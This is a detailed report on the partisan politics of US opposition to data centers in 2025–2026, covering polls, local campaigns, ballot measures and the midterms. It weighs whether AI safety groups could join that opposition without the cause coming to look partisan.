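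This order has several possible explanations. People already know what a dry well or a polluted river is like, and they know some ways to protest about one. Extinction is harder to picture, and an ordinary person may not see what they could do about it. Some people probably also think the extinction claim is false. If people don't know how to help, AI safety advocates might fix the problem by giving them a specific task, but that won't work if people don't believe the warning.

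An overall ranking can't show whether Republicans and Democrats responded to the same arguments. If each person read a single argument, only about 300 people read each one. In an American sample, perhaps a third of those would be Republicans, too few to compare the parties with much confidence. Social Change Lab's earlier funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, proposed experiments in both the United States and Britain, and British results would be even less informative about Republicans.

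In an online experiment, Brodeur and colleagues found that negative messages about AI and the environment increased support for regulation and reduced support for government subsidies. It made little difference whether a scientist or a journalist delivered the message. This is encouraging for people who want an alliance, but the experiment didn't test the partisan association that skeptics fear, because neither messenger was a Democratic politician or an environmental group.

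AI safety groups thus face an unpleasant tradeoff, because the argument most likely to bring out a crowd may also be the one that makes the crowd most partisan. Gallup's March figures give a rough idea of the size of the problem. Suppose that the two parties are equally large, and ignore independents. If everyone who opposed a local data center joined a campaign, about 54 percent of the members would be Democrats:

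75 / (75 + 63) ≈ 54%

If only people who worried a great deal about the environmental impact joined, about 67 percent would be Democrats:

56 / (56 + 27) ≈ 67%

The environmental argument would attract enough Democrats to take the campaign from nearly balanced to two-thirds Democratic, without putting off any Republicans. Reporters and Republican politicians would then see a mostly Democratic crowd, and some would describe the cause as Democratic.

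A campaign about water and bills might avoid some of this. In December 2025, *Views of AI and data centers* (Russell, Smith and Cousens, 2025) found that the most appealing approach to building data centers was to protect consumers from both high costs and environmental harm. Campaigners may therefore be able to keep the environment in their message if they lead with costs. But nobody seems to have tested whether water alone mobilizes people as well as environmental harm in general does, or whether it works equally well in both parties.

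### How often is AI the reason?

GoodPower's chief executive thinks feelings about AI drive much of the opposition to data centers. Seb Wride of the polling company Public First similarly argues, in ITIF's *Data Centers Are Americans' Least Favored Form of Development* (2026), that the opposition reflects "growing concern about AI in general". Public First and ITIF, a technology-policy think tank, surveyed 2,007 adults in August, and a majority supported building data centers for uses such as online banking. If people objected only to water use and noise, a data center's purpose shouldn't matter so much.

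Between the Annenberg Public Policy Center's spring and summer surveys, opposition to local data centers rose by 12 points, while people's expectations about AI and views on regulating it hardly changed. Dislike of AI could explain why many people opposed data centers in the first place, but it is a weaker explanation for the rapid increase, unless people who already disliked AI had only recently connected it with data centers.

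Even if Wride is right, few opponents seem to have AI risk in mind. Respondents to Annenberg's summer survey were most negative about AI's effects on privacy, children's safety online and jobs. In the open-ended answers, 13 to 18 percent mentioned distrust or dislike of AI, and only some of them could have meant that AI might escape human control. An AI safety group that joined these campaigns would meet many people who dislike AI but would have to persuade most of them that AI could cause a catastrophe.

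## Who organizes against data centers on the ground?

The national campaign against data centers is mostly run by people on the left, but local campaigns have leaders from both parties.

### The claim that this is a left-wing movement

City Journal, the magazine of the conservative Manhattan Institute, describes opposition to data centers as "a unifying cause" for some of the country's most ardent left-wing groups. It argues that these groups use the issue to draw ordinary Americans into their politics.

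Much of its evidence concerns the Democratic Socialists of America (DSA). At an online DSA event on June 21, Astra Taylor, a veteran of the Occupy Wall Street protests, described data centers as physical places where communities could organize and "push back on the billionaire agenda". She called the cause one of the biggest political opportunities she had ever seen. DSA chapters have campaigned in Seattle, in Arizona and around Washington, D.C. In Ithaca, New York, DSA members on the city council said they intended to "electorally punish" people who had supported a data center there.

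The City Journal article traces the movement to 2017, when the Latino activist group Mijente began a campaign against technology companies that supply immigration authorities. Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) instead traces it to Memphis, where Black-led groups challenged xAI over pollution. Both accounts probably give one set of activists too much credit. City Journal itself acknowledges that local environmental groups and historic preservation advocates led the early opposition in Virginia, the country's main hub for data centers.

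The evidence about DSA gives good reason to think that the organized left has taken up the cause, but not that the left controls it. The article also credits the activist group Honor the Earth with some of the most significant victories over data centers, then cites $64 billion in blocked or delayed projects, a figure that covers all local opposition, whoever organized it.

### Which environmental groups want a national moratorium?

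In June 2026, more than 500 groups signed a letter asking Congress for a national data center moratorium, more than twice as many as in December. Most of them work on the environment, climate change or environmental justice, according to *Climate Activists Take on a New Foe* (Yoder, 2026). Food and Water Watch led the effort, and the signers included Greenpeace USA, GreenLatinos and the climate group Third Act.

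The Sierra Club, the Natural Resources Defense Council and the Nature Conservancy did not. The Sierra Club wants stricter rules for data centers, which it says "can and should be powered with renewable energy". Thomas Meyer of Food and Water Watch replies that clean power doesn't solve the problem, because data centers take it from other customers. Amazon, for example, outbid a Washington state utility for a huge solar farm in Oregon.

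Meyer suspects that some large environmental groups are following Democratic leaders, many of whom have been friendly to data centers. He remembers the same gap between local activists and established organizations during the campaigns against fracking. If he is right, more of the big groups will join the national campaign as Democratic politicians turn against data centers, and the campaign will look more partisan than it does now.

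Yoder also gives better evidence for part of City Journal's claim than the magazine does. Saul Levin was campaigns director of the Green New Deal Network, a coalition of climate, labor and social justice organizations that closed at the end of 2025. He now runs a group chat of about 350 data center opponents in 40 states. Local branches of the Sunrise Movement, the youth climate group that made the Green New Deal famous, are fighting data centers in Dallas, Denver, Pittsburgh and Lansing, Michigan. So people who built the left's main climate campaign are helping local opponents find one another.

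But Levin doesn't ask those opponents to adopt his politics. He says organizers keep telling him they don't care whether someone comes because of climate change, ugly buildings or hatred of AI. Lauren Redfield, a volunteer with the Washington AI Resistance, similarly argues that activists can't rely on the liberal West Coast, because developers propose most data centers in rural areas.

### How much of it is degrowth?

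Very little of the opposition is degrowth politics, even on the left. DSA chapters in Arizona and around Washington, D.C., want community control of electric utilities, which is about who owns the power system rather than how much it should produce. The Sierra Club would accept data centers that run on renewable energy. City Journal calls the activists "neo-Luddites" but never mentions degrowth.

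Austin Baurichter, an organizer of the bipartisan group Conserve Ohio, made the statement that comes closest to degrowth. His group wants to ban large data centers throughout the state. He said he did not want "one single shovel full of dirt moved ever again" for a data center anywhere in the world, and that he would gladly give up some of his internet connection to have water to drink, according to WVXU's *2026 vote will impact potential ballot issue to ban big data centers* (2026). He is willing to consume less, but he was talking about one industry, not the whole economy.

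Other opponents want much less. Nick Owens, a Republican who helped found Conserve Ohio, would consider data centers on old industrial sites. Angela Huffman, who organized against a project in Upper Sandusky, Ohio, and leads the farm advocacy group Farm Action, said she doesn't oppose AI or development in general, according to WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* (2026). Calling the movement degrowth would misdescribe most of the people involved.

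### How many groups are there, and which officials back them?

Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs, publishes the most widely cited counts of local opposition. It found 833 groups in the first quarter of 2026, about twice as many as before, according to The Next Web's *Grassroots opposition blocked $130 billion in US data center projects*. It found 843 in its next report, according to Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026).

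The table shows how much construction opponents blocked or delayed. The figures for early 2026 come from Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026*.

| Period | Projects blocked or delayed | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024–March 2025 | 16 | $64 billion | WIRED |
| March–June 2025 | 17 | $98 billion | WIRED |
| January–March 2026 | At least 75 | About $130 billion | Data Center Watch |
| April–June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion | Tom's Hardware |

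These totals make the opposition look more successful than it is, because they combine canceled projects with ones that were only delayed. In the first period, opponents blocked 6 projects and delayed 10. Miquel Vila, who wrote the 2025 reports, told WIRED that opposition may have grown partly because companies proposed more data centers.

The counts don't show the groups' politics. But City Journal names DSA campaigns in only a handful of places, so even if each campaign had its own group, those groups would be a tiny share of the 843. Grist describes the movement as "a series of distinct fights", in which even people on the same side may have different reasons, from light pollution to existential fears about AI.

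Data Center Watch's first report, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, reviewed public statements by elected officials in districts where developers had proposed a data center of more than 50 megawatts. Of the officials who opposed the projects, 55 percent were Republicans and 45 percent were Democrats.

This rules out the idea that only Democrats were resisting, but it doesn't mean that Republican officials were more likely to resist. The report notes that large projects tend to be in Republican states, where there are more Republican officials to begin with. Suppose that 65 percent of all officials in those districts were Republicans. Democrats would then have been about one and a half times as likely to oppose a project:

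(45 / 35) ÷ (55 / 65) ≈ 1.5

The count also ended in March 2025, before most of the growth in opposition, and the public summaries of Data Center Watch's 2026 reports don't repeat it. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026), which accompanied the latest report, says only that both Democratic-controlled and Republican-controlled states had advanced restrictions. It also lists local governments that acted before any developer had applied. Santa Fe County, New Mexico, which is heavily Democratic, paused construction for 18 months, and Independence County, Arkansas, which is heavily Republican, paused it through 2031 because of a water shortage. The city council of Jefferson, Texas, unanimously passed a resolution against data centers.

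In South Carolina, South Dakota and Michigan, opposition to proposed data centers is either bipartisan or mainly Republican, according to Fortune (2026). Republicans control South Carolina's government, and some of them are behind a bill there to restrict tax incentives for data centers.

### Local campaigns, won and lost

Many American towns elect their councils without party labels, and news reports on data center disputes seldom give the members' parties. This makes it easier to find out who started a campaign against a data center than how each party's officials voted on the project.

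Conserve Ohio grew out of a dispute in Mt. Orab, a village of 4,300 people east of Cincinnati. A data center developer bought about 1,000 acres of farmland and woods there in 2024 and 2025, and nondisclosure agreements kept residents from learning much more. Owens, a local lawyer and lifelong Republican, tried to find out what was planned. He met another lawyer and a real estate agent who were just as alarmed, and they built a network of Democrats, Republicans and independents in nearly all of Ohio's 88 counties, according to KJZZ's *How a lifelong Republican came to lead the data center battle* (2026).

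Owens talks about preserving a small-town way of life, but he also objects to noise, emissions and pollution.

In November 2026, Conserve Ohio supported charter amendments to prohibit large data centers in ten cities and villages, and all ten passed (Ruddock, 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*). A statewide ban will be harder to achieve. The group will probably need more than 459,000 valid signatures to put a constitutional amendment on the ballot in 2027, and Baurichter estimated in mid-November that it had about 150,000 signatures.

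The group endorsed no candidate for statewide office. After the election, Baurichter dismissed the Democratic governor-elect's plan for a conditional moratorium as "political doublespeak". That independence should make it harder for Republicans to call the group a Democratic front.

The campaign in Grove City, near Columbus, began with Patricia Spillman's farm, which her family has worked since 1861. In May 2026 the developer Headwaters asked the city to annex 310 acres across the road for a data center campus. Spillman refused to sell, but other landowners agreed to. One 32-acre plot went for about $47,000 an acre, when large parcels in the area usually sold for closer to $20,000, according to WVXU's *From Trenton to Grove City, data centers are on Ohio ballots* (2026). Property rights couldn't unite the neighbors, because some of them had agreed to sell.

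Spillman and two other residents, Jen Belt and Karen Church, alerted everyone within three miles and pressed the city council for a moratorium. The council passed a one-year moratorium in June. The group didn't want to repeat the fight every time a developer arrived, so it proposed a charter amendment that would require a citywide vote on any project that occupies at least 50 acres, draws more than 20 megawatts or uses more than 500,000 gallons of water a day. The amendment passed with 54.6 percent of the vote, one of the narrowest results in Ohio.

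Seattle is closer to what City Journal describes. Climate activists, including the group 350 Seattle, joined the push for a moratorium in the spring of 2026 after news that the city might get five large data centers. Together, the centers would have needed about a third as much power as Seattle uses on a typical day. The council passed the moratorium unanimously in June. Yoder quotes a local organizer who found it "a very good on-ramp" for people who felt powerless about climate change.

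Even a broad coalition can fail to stop a data center. In southern New Mexico, ranchers, farmers and environmentalists all worried about how much water would be used by Project Jupiter, a $165 billion complex that Oracle and OpenAI are building near the Mexican border. The Center for Biological Diversity, an environmental group, challenged the state's approval of well permits, arguing that officials had ignored public notice rules. Samantha Barncastle Salopek, a water rights lawyer from a pecan-farming family, raised farmers' and ranchers' fears about their water while running for the county commission as a Republican. Construction was still going ahead in August, according to Levy (2026), in *Here's all the ways that data center controversies have transformed the midterm*.

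OpenAI and Oracle broke ground in Saline Township, Michigan, where residents had protested about farmland. *Data centers are a political issue crossing party lines* (Keith, 2026) reports that a Democratic Senate candidate held a rally in front of the site two months later. A Democrat can therefore become the spokesman for a local campaign with a conservative-sounding complaint, even if the campaign didn't choose one.

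Data center opponents in Port Washington, Wisconsin, were partly defeated. *Wisconsin city passes nation's first anti-data-center referendum* (Katzenberger, 2026) reports that the city's voters approved restrictions on future data centers by about two to one in April 2026, but the city already had a project that President Trump supported. Opponents seem to do best before a company has its land, permits and financing.

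Trade workers have supported data centers elsewhere, as they did in Westfield, Massachusetts. Levy found that members of building trades unions regularly come to crowded council meetings to answer complaints about data centers, but executives rarely do.

In Indianapolis, opponents lost a 6–2 vote on rezoning land for a data center. Someone later fired several shots into the home of Ron Gibson, a council member, and left a note reading "no data centers", according to Bisnow. City Journal cites an activist who appeared to justify the attack. One attack is poor evidence of how hundreds of local groups behave, but critics could use it against anyone who joined those groups, including an AI safety organization.

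### What voters decided in November 2026

On November 3, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers and favored new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Truthout (2026) reported that bans won 77 percent of the vote in Edgewater, a city in a Republican part of Florida, and 82 percent in Alhambra, in heavily Democratic Los Angeles County.

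The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people. Its voters rejected a rule that would have required public hearings before the local government approved large industrial projects, such as a 100-megawatt data center, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*. Their vote against requiring hearings doesn't necessarily mean they would welcome a data center.

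There are also other totals. Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) uses a count by Rosebud Consulting, WOWO uses one from the Ohio Capital Journal, and Chen's *Election results 2026* (2026) uses one from Ballotpedia, a website that tracks elections.

| Count | Period | Measures | For limits | Against limits | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Law Review | November 3 | 41 | 40 | 1 | 0 |
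| Rosebud, from Fox 2 Detroit | November | 45 | 44 | 1 | – |
| Ohio Capital Journal, from WOWO | November | 47 | 44 | 1 | 2 |
| Ballotpedia, from Chen | All of 2026 | At least 50 | 46 | 1 | At least 3 |

The totals of 44 out of 45 and 44 out of 47 differ only because the second includes two results that officials were still counting. Ballotpedia's total is higher because it covers the whole year, including the June vote in Monterey Park, California, where 88 percent approved a permanent ban, according to Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*.

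The counts of 41 and 45 probably differ because trackers made different decisions about what to count as one measure. Wilmington, Ohio, held four referendums on rezoning land near a single proposed campus. WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) also lists votes to recall officials who had supported data centers, which some trackers may leave out. Piqua recalled three city commissioners and Urbana recalled its mayor, all with at least 70 percent of the vote. The overall result is the same either way, since each count has only one community on the other side.

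Capital B reported that voters everywhere except Harwood either banned construction or halted all planned facilities, but many of the measures were narrower. Some applied only to data centers above a certain size, and some lasted as little as 180 days. Eleven of Ohio's 21 measures were bans, and those passed with an average of about 73 percent of the vote. Judging by WVXU's descriptions, only three of the 11 cover every data center. The other eight allow small ones, usually up to 25 megawatts. Ohio projects that already have permits or are under construction will mostly go ahead.

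The towns that voted were also far from a random sample. More than half of the measures began as citizen initiatives, according to Capital B, so those places had enough determined opponents to collect signatures. In an October poll by Ohio Northern University, 57 percent of Ohio adults supported legal restrictions and size limits on the largest data centers, according to Fox 2 Detroit. That is 16 points below the average vote for the Ohio bans. Differences in wording and turnout could explain part of the gap, but a typical Ohio town would probably approve a ban by a smaller margin than the towns that voted.

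The published results don't show how Republicans voted, but when the margin is large enough, we can calculate a minimum level of Republican support. In Edgewater, 23 percent of voters opposed the ban. Even if all of them were Republicans, most Republicans must have supported the ban, provided Republicans cast more than 46 percent of the votes. In Grove City, about 45 percent voted against the charter amendment, so it could have passed with most Republicans opposed unless they cast more than 90 percent of the votes.

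## Have the national parties taken sides on data centers?

The national parties have only partly taken sides on data centers. President Trump defends data centers and most leading Democrats want tighter rules for them, but many Republican politicians also want tighter rules, and Democrats are divided over a moratorium.

In late 2025 neither party had a settled position. The Democrats who won that November's elections for governor in Virginia and New Jersey had complained about data centers' effect on electricity bills, but they asked for data centers to pay more, not for a halt. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri and a few other Republicans had also raised concerns about electricity rates, according to Fortune (2025), while the Trump administration was making AI infrastructure a priority. In December Ron DeSantis, Florida's Republican governor, went further and proposed letting local governments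 reject large data centers and stopping utilities from passing the costs on to residents.

*Big Tech's AI boom hits voters hard*, published that November by the conservative site The Blaze, warned that Democrats were taking over an issue that ought to suit the right. It argued that Trump's support for data centers had silenced the conservative grassroots, and that Republicans would be in "open revolt" if Kamala Harris had promoted data centers as hard as he did. That is roughly what the theory of elite cues predicts. But by the following summer, many Republican politicians had stopped following Trump's cue.

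### Trump and the Republicans who broke with him

Trump defended data centers throughout the campaign. On August 31, 2026, he wrote on Truth Social that communities should refuse them only if they want to be "backwards and poor", and he promised jobs and much lower taxes to those that accept them, according to FOX 32 Chicago's *Data centers become a political flashpoint after midterms*. At a rally in Ohio, he said data centers would go to China if the state turned them away.

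He has been more flexible about who pays. He has asked developers to protect communities from higher energy costs and said he would sign a Republican bill on the subject. This leaves Republicans some room to criticize data centers without opposing him on everything.

About 80 percent of planned data centers are in mostly Republican states, according to figures from the research company Cleanview in CBS News' *Data center boom puts Republicans in a bind before midterm elections* (2026). Republican governors and legislators had often invited data centers to their states, so they were the obvious people to blame when voters turned against the projects.

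Governor Greg Abbott of Texas made the best-known reversal. In November 2025 he called his state the "epicenter of AI development". In August 2026 he paused environmental permits and grid connections for new data centers and promised to end a state tax break worth more than $1 billion a year. After the advocacy group Public Citizen found that Texas was still issuing some permits, the state shut down its automatic system, Nazzaro and Frazin reported.

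*The GOP's Data Center Panic* (Elliott, 2026) describes several more reversals that month. Ken Paxton, the Texas attorney general and Republican nominee for the Senate, proposed blocking data centers that could use Chinese technology. Representative Byron Donalds, running for governor of Florida, had mocked opponents of data centers and told them, "There ain't no bans coming." Within weeks he spent more than $2 million on an ad that promised to protect the state from data centers.

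The National Republican Senatorial Committee, which runs the party's Senate campaigns, was worried mostly about Ohio. In an August memo, it called data centers "the anchor hanging around Husted's neck", referring to Senator Jon Husted, who was lieutenant governor when Ohio gave data centers large tax exemptions. It also predicted that if he lost and data centers got the blame, politicians across the country would "not go near the next one", according to Truthout. The committee may have exaggerated, since such a warning could also encourage technology companies to donate, but the memo does show that Republican strategists saw support for data centers as a weakness.

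### Democrats who did not want a moratorium

Few Democrats in Congress supported a national moratorium on data centers before the election. At the start of July, *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill* (Siegel and Portuondo, 2026) reported that a House committee was about to vote on data center energy legislation without considering a moratorium.

Democratic governors were also divided. Maine's legislature passed what would have been the first statewide moratorium, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul ordered a one-year ban on large data centers, which was in place by August, according to the Associated Press' *How Data Center Controversies Have Transformed the Midterm Elections* (2026). In 2025, Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania celebrated an Amazon project as the largest investment in the state's history. He later withdrew fast-track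 approval for new data centers but did not call for a halt.

Some opposition to halting construction also comes from the left. *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution*, an article in the socialist magazine Jacobin, calls moratoria a "massive strategic blunder for the Left". It accepts that their supporters want to stop wealth from becoming more concentrated, but argues that a halt would probably make concentration worse. For example, companies with data centers already running could face fewer new competitors.

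Disagreement among Democrats makes it harder for opponents to present a moratorium as the party's official position. That disagreement may not last, however. Mills's veto and the July report both came before candidates in both parties began competing to sound tough on data centers.

### What the candidates promised

The table shows what the nominees said in seven of the most closely watched statewide races, all of which Democrats won. It draws on Elliott, CBS News, Nazzaro and Frazin, an election analysis by Slade and colleagues, and ABC News' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026), an Associated Press story.

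| Race | Democrat | Republican |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio, Senate | Sherrod Brown: a moratorium | Jon Husted: data centers pay their own power costs |
| Ohio, governor | Amy Acton: a conditional moratorium | Vivek Ramaswamy: an immediate halt to new approvals |
| Texas, governor | Gina Hinojosa: an immediate statewide moratorium | Greg Abbott: a pause on permits and grid connections |
| Texas, Senate | James Talarico: tighter restrictions | Ken Paxton: no sales tax break, criminal liability for some harms to children |
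| Michigan, Senate | Abdul El-Sayed: data centers pay their own power costs and limit water use | Mike Rogers: a one-year moratorium |
| Wisconsin, governor | David Crowley: a moratorium, after first opposing one | Tom Tiffany: no tax incentives |
| Pennsylvania, governor | Josh Shapiro: no more fast-track approval | Stacy Garrity: a temporary moratorium |

Support for pausing data centers did not follow party lines. In Michigan and Pennsylvania, the Republican candidate asked for a halt and the Democrat did not. In Wisconsin, the Republican, Tiffany, called his Democratic opponent "Data Center David Crowley", and Crowley moved toward a moratorium under that pressure. On climate change, by contrast, Republican candidates didn't compete with Democrats to promise the deepest cuts in emissions.

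Voters still heard about data centers much more from Democrats than from Republicans. ABC News reported that campaigns spent more than $380 million on television ads mentioning data centers, with Democrats outspending Republicans by more than three to one. Merkley and Stecula's research on climate change suggests that this kind of imbalance can put Republicans off a cause. It evidently hadn't by election day, perhaps because the Republican ads and promises voters did hear mostly agreed with the Democratic ones.

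### The results

Democrats won the House with at least 259 of 435 seats, according to The New Republic's *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?* (2026), and the Senate with 56 of 100 seats, according to American Journal News' *Dems take first steps to curb data center expansion* (2026).

In Ohio, Brown ran ads that called Husted "the face of data centers in Ohio" and beat him. In Texas, Hinojosa called Abbott's pause one "in name only" and beat him, becoming the first Democrat to win the governorship in more than three decades. Steinhauser, the former Republican campaign manager, thought Abbott might have done better if he had turned against data centers sooner. But he told Nazzaro and Frazin that he couldn't say this would have saved Abbott, who was losing by too much.

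The Associated Press published Data Center Watch's count of the winning governors' positions. The count covered the 34 races that the AP had called by November 6.

| Position of the winner | Governors |
|---|---|
| Supports a ban or moratorium | 12 |
| Supports stronger regulation or restrictions, but not a ban or moratorium | 20 |
| Neither | 2 |

The second row assumes that everyone who supports a ban also counts as supporting stronger regulation. Republicans won at least three governorships (Florida, Tennessee and South Carolina), so if the AP had called those races, at least one of the 32 governors who favor tighter rules must be a Republican. The count groups governors who want more disclosure about water use with those who want much stricter limits, so it is better evidence that few winners defended the industry than that the winners agree on what to do.

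Slade and colleagues counted at least 47 winning congressional candidates who had campaigned for a federal moratorium, 17 of whom took seats from Republicans. That is far more than the bill's ten House sponsors in June. But even if all 47 were in the House, they would be only about 18 percent of its Democrats (47 / 259).

### What the exit polls leave unproven

In NBC's exit poll, 56 percent of voters said data centers were "crucial" (23 percent) or a "major" factor (33 percent) in their vote for Congress. Sunnucks reports in *Blue blowout* that Democrats made up 65 percent of that group and 64 percent of the voters who opposed a data center in their community.

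"Democrats" here almost certainly means people who voted for Democratic candidates. Since 76 percent of voters opposed a local data center, the second figure would otherwise mean that

0.76 × 0.64 ≈ 49%

of all voters were both opposed and Democrats by identity, and neither party normally has that many supporters in the electorate.

If so, data centers clearly went together with voting Democratic. Democrats led by 19 points among women and 2 points among men, according to KJZZ's *See how Latinos, young voters and other demographic groups fueled Democrats' big wins* (2026), which implies that they won about 55 percent of the national vote. Their share among the 44 percent of voters who did not call data centers a major factor would then be roughly

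(55 − 0.56 × 65) / 0.44 ≈ 42%.

That is 23 points lower than their share among voters who did. The estimate is rough because it combines two different polls.

This could mean that data centers won votes for Democrats, or that people who had already decided to vote for Democrats were more likely to call data centers important after months of Democratic ads about them. Voters in an exit poll report their vote and their reasons at the same time, so the results can't show which explanation is right. The question also seems to have covered both AI and data centers, so someone worried about losing a job to AI could have answered yes without caring about data centers.

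Only 3 percent of voters in an October NBC poll named data centers as the country's most important issue, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). This is consistent with the 56 percent figure, because a voter can consider several issues crucial but only one the most important. Reason also reports that voters' main concern about data centers is electricity prices, and that the largest group in the October poll put the cost of living first. If so, the poll counted some of the anger about data centers as concern about the cost of living.

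The larger difficulty is that Democrats gained almost everywhere. Compared with 2024, men moved 16 points toward them, women moved 13, and voters under 30 moved 34. CBS News (2026) called the election a referendum on Trump, with most voters disapproving of his tariffs, the war with Iran and his immigration policy. Republicans who supported data centers would have lost many of those races anyway. *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown* (Edwards, 2026) cites a Newsweek analysis that found that the members of Congress most in favor of data centers were the most likely to lose. But if most of those members were Republicans, they would have done badly regardless of their position on data centers.

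Ohio has the same problem. CBS News (2026) found that people who opposed a local data center voted for Brown, but so did independents, younger voters and people who thought the economy was bad. Many voters must have belonged to several of these groups.

### Did places with data centers swing further?

A better test is whether Democrats gained more in places with data centers than in similar places without them.

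A large data center is under construction in Vineland, New Jersey, where residents packed public meetings to oppose it. One of the developers had called support from Jeff Van Drew, the Republican congressman for New Jersey's second district, "critical" to the project. Van Drew won by 17 points in 2024 and lost by 3 in 2026, a swing of 20 points. Judging by the shifts among men and women, the national swing was about 14 or 15 points. That would have left him narrowly ahead, so something beyond the national swing seems to have contributed to his defeat.

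Data centers are a plausible explanation for the result, especially since the winner, Zack Mullock, did best in the county where the project is. But that county also has a large Latino population, and Latino voters swung 21 points toward Democrats nationally. Mullock told The New Republic that he wasn't sure how much the issue had mattered, and that the question he heard most often was whether he would be a decent human being.

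The Economist looked for the same pattern in national polling before the election, in an analysis that the Hindustan Times republished as *Data centres are turning Trump voters into Democrats*. It matched almost 150,000 survey respondents with their nearest data center and adjusted statistically for demographic differences. Until May, people within two kilometers of a data center planned to vote much like everyone else. After that, the share planning to vote for a Democrat rose from 54 to 61 percent in this group and from 53 to 55 percent nationally. About 17 percent of Trump's 2024 voters who lived that close said they would back a Democrat, compared with 6 percent of his voters elsewhere.

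The timing makes this the most persuasive evidence that data centers themselves changed how people voted. The politics of data centers changed between May and October, while the kinds of people who live near them probably stayed much the same. It still isn't proof, because relatively few people live within two kilometers of a data center, which makes the figures for them less certain, and a model based on demographics can miss other differences, such as how fast local rents or electricity prices are rising. The result is also somewhat at odds with Pew's finding that people near data centers and people far from them have similar opinions. Perhaps living close to one makes people care more about the issue when they vote without making them more likely to be opposed.

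Even if data centers caused all the difference that The Economist found, they would probably have moved the result in a whole county or district by much less, because most voters there live farther from them. An extra point or two could still decide a close race, but it would be small compared with a national swing of 14 or 15 points.

However, Democrats who featured data centers in their ads tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't, according to Reason. It argues that so many Republicans had also turned against data centers that the ads no longer set Democrats apart. The choice of districts may also have contributed. The committee that runs Democrats' House campaigns promoted such ads in nearly half of the races it targeted, while Democrats in safe seats, who win by the largest margins, had little need of them.

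Data centers most likely helped Democrats somewhat in some places but decided very few races. Politicians may still act as if the effect were larger, because a party's response to a loss depends on why it thinks it lost. A Republican who saw Husted and Abbott lose could become wary of data centers without rigorous evidence that the issue caused their defeats.

### What each party has done since the election

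Democrats have done more so far, although they don't take control of Congress until January.

- *A national moratorium.* On November 17, Representatives Jim McGovern and Chellie Pingree and two newly elected members called for Congress to pass the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). Sanders wrote that there were "no more excuses" for Democrats.
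- *Public lands.* At least a dozen Democrats in Congress have proposed or endorsed bans on data centers on federal land, American Journal News reported. Trump's administration wants to build there, partly to get around state and local opposition.
- *Taxes.* Senator Ron Wyden, who will chair the committee responsible for taxes, has drafted a tax on data centers' revenue. Senator Ruben Gallego has suggested a rate of 10 percent.

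The November 17 press conference was the kind of event that worries skeptics of an alliance. McGovern appealed to "Americans from across the political spectrum", but the lawmakers there were Democrats and the host, Food and Water Watch, is an environmental group. One of the new members, Will Lawrence of Michigan, co-founded the Sunrise Movement, the youth climate group. A conservative commentator could cite this as proof that the moratorium is a climate campaign.

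Hawley made the most striking Republican statement on November 11, when he listed a moratorium on data centers among five things that Senate Republicans should do before they lost their majority. The others included defunding Planned Parenthood and suspending the gas tax. Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) also mentions Senator Roger Marshall of Kansas, who said in July that he would support local moratoria. Hawley didn't name a bill in his post, and it isn't clear that he would accept the conditions in Sanders's bill. But including a moratorium in a list of conservative demands may do more than any bipartisan slogan to keep the idea from looking left-wing.

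Some conservatives objected at once. Townhall's *Republican Senator Josh Hawley Has Called for a Nationwide Data Center Moratorium* (2026) accused Republicans of giving up long-term growth for short-term popularity, and argued that politicians who had failed to modernize the power grid were now blaming technology for high bills. Republican voters had heard few such arguments from people they trust. If more conservative outlets make them, Republicans' opinion of data centers could start to recover.

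Other proposals have support in both parties. *The Outlook For Data Center Tax Policy In The 120th Congress* (2026), from the law firm Mayer Brown, describes a bill by Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, that would impose a tax on data centers equal to the full value of any state or local incentives they receive. Moreno, like Wyden and several other Democrats, would also stop data centers from deducting the full cost of their equipment at once. The firm adds that the newly elected Democrats "are not fully aligned" on data centers.

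The House had already passed a bill, with large majorities of both parties, that would make state regulators consider charging data centers for the electricity they use, according to News From The States' *Trump likes data centers. Congress seems stuck* (2026). Senate Democrats blocked Husted's version, the Ratepayer Protection Act, a few weeks before an election in which he needed something to show voters. Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, called it "fakery", and he had a point, since regulators would have had to hold hearings but not to adopt any rule. Still, Democrats in the House had supported the bill, and both parties seem to have wanted credit for the issue at least as much as they wanted the law.

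Two Republican and two Democratic senators have sponsored a bill that would speed up permits for energy projects. *Voters Just Rejected Data Centers and Big Tech*, published in the left-wing magazine *The Nation*, criticizes the bill, arguing that it would help the industry build more data centers. Supporters reply that the bill would make data centers pay their share of the cost of expanding the grid.

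### Do Democrats now own the issue?

One reading of the election is that data centers have become a Democratic issue. Democrats paid for most of the ads and won most of the important races. In a Hart Research exit poll for Climate Power, voters in battleground areas preferred Democrats to Republicans on data centers by 21 points (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge*, 2026). Climate Power had urged Democrats to campaign on data centers, so it had a reason to publicize such a figure, but some Democratic advantage is easy to believe after a year in which Trump was the industry's most famous defender.

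The other reading is that Republicans will move toward their own voters. CBS News found that most Republicans who voted in November opposed a local data center. Hawley and Moreno have already moved that way, and the Senate committee predicted in its memo that others would. The industry also has little besides money to offer Republican candidates to make up for its unpopularity, and money was not enough for Husted to win.

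Both readings could be right. The public can trust one party more on an issue without the other party's voters taking the opposite side. Republicans have often had an advantage on crime, for example, but Democratic voters also want less of it. Democrats could gain a similar advantage on data centers, and AI safety groups that worked with data center opponents would then be joining a popular cause associated with Democrats. That carries some risk of making AI safety look partisan, but less than joining a cause that most Republicans reject.

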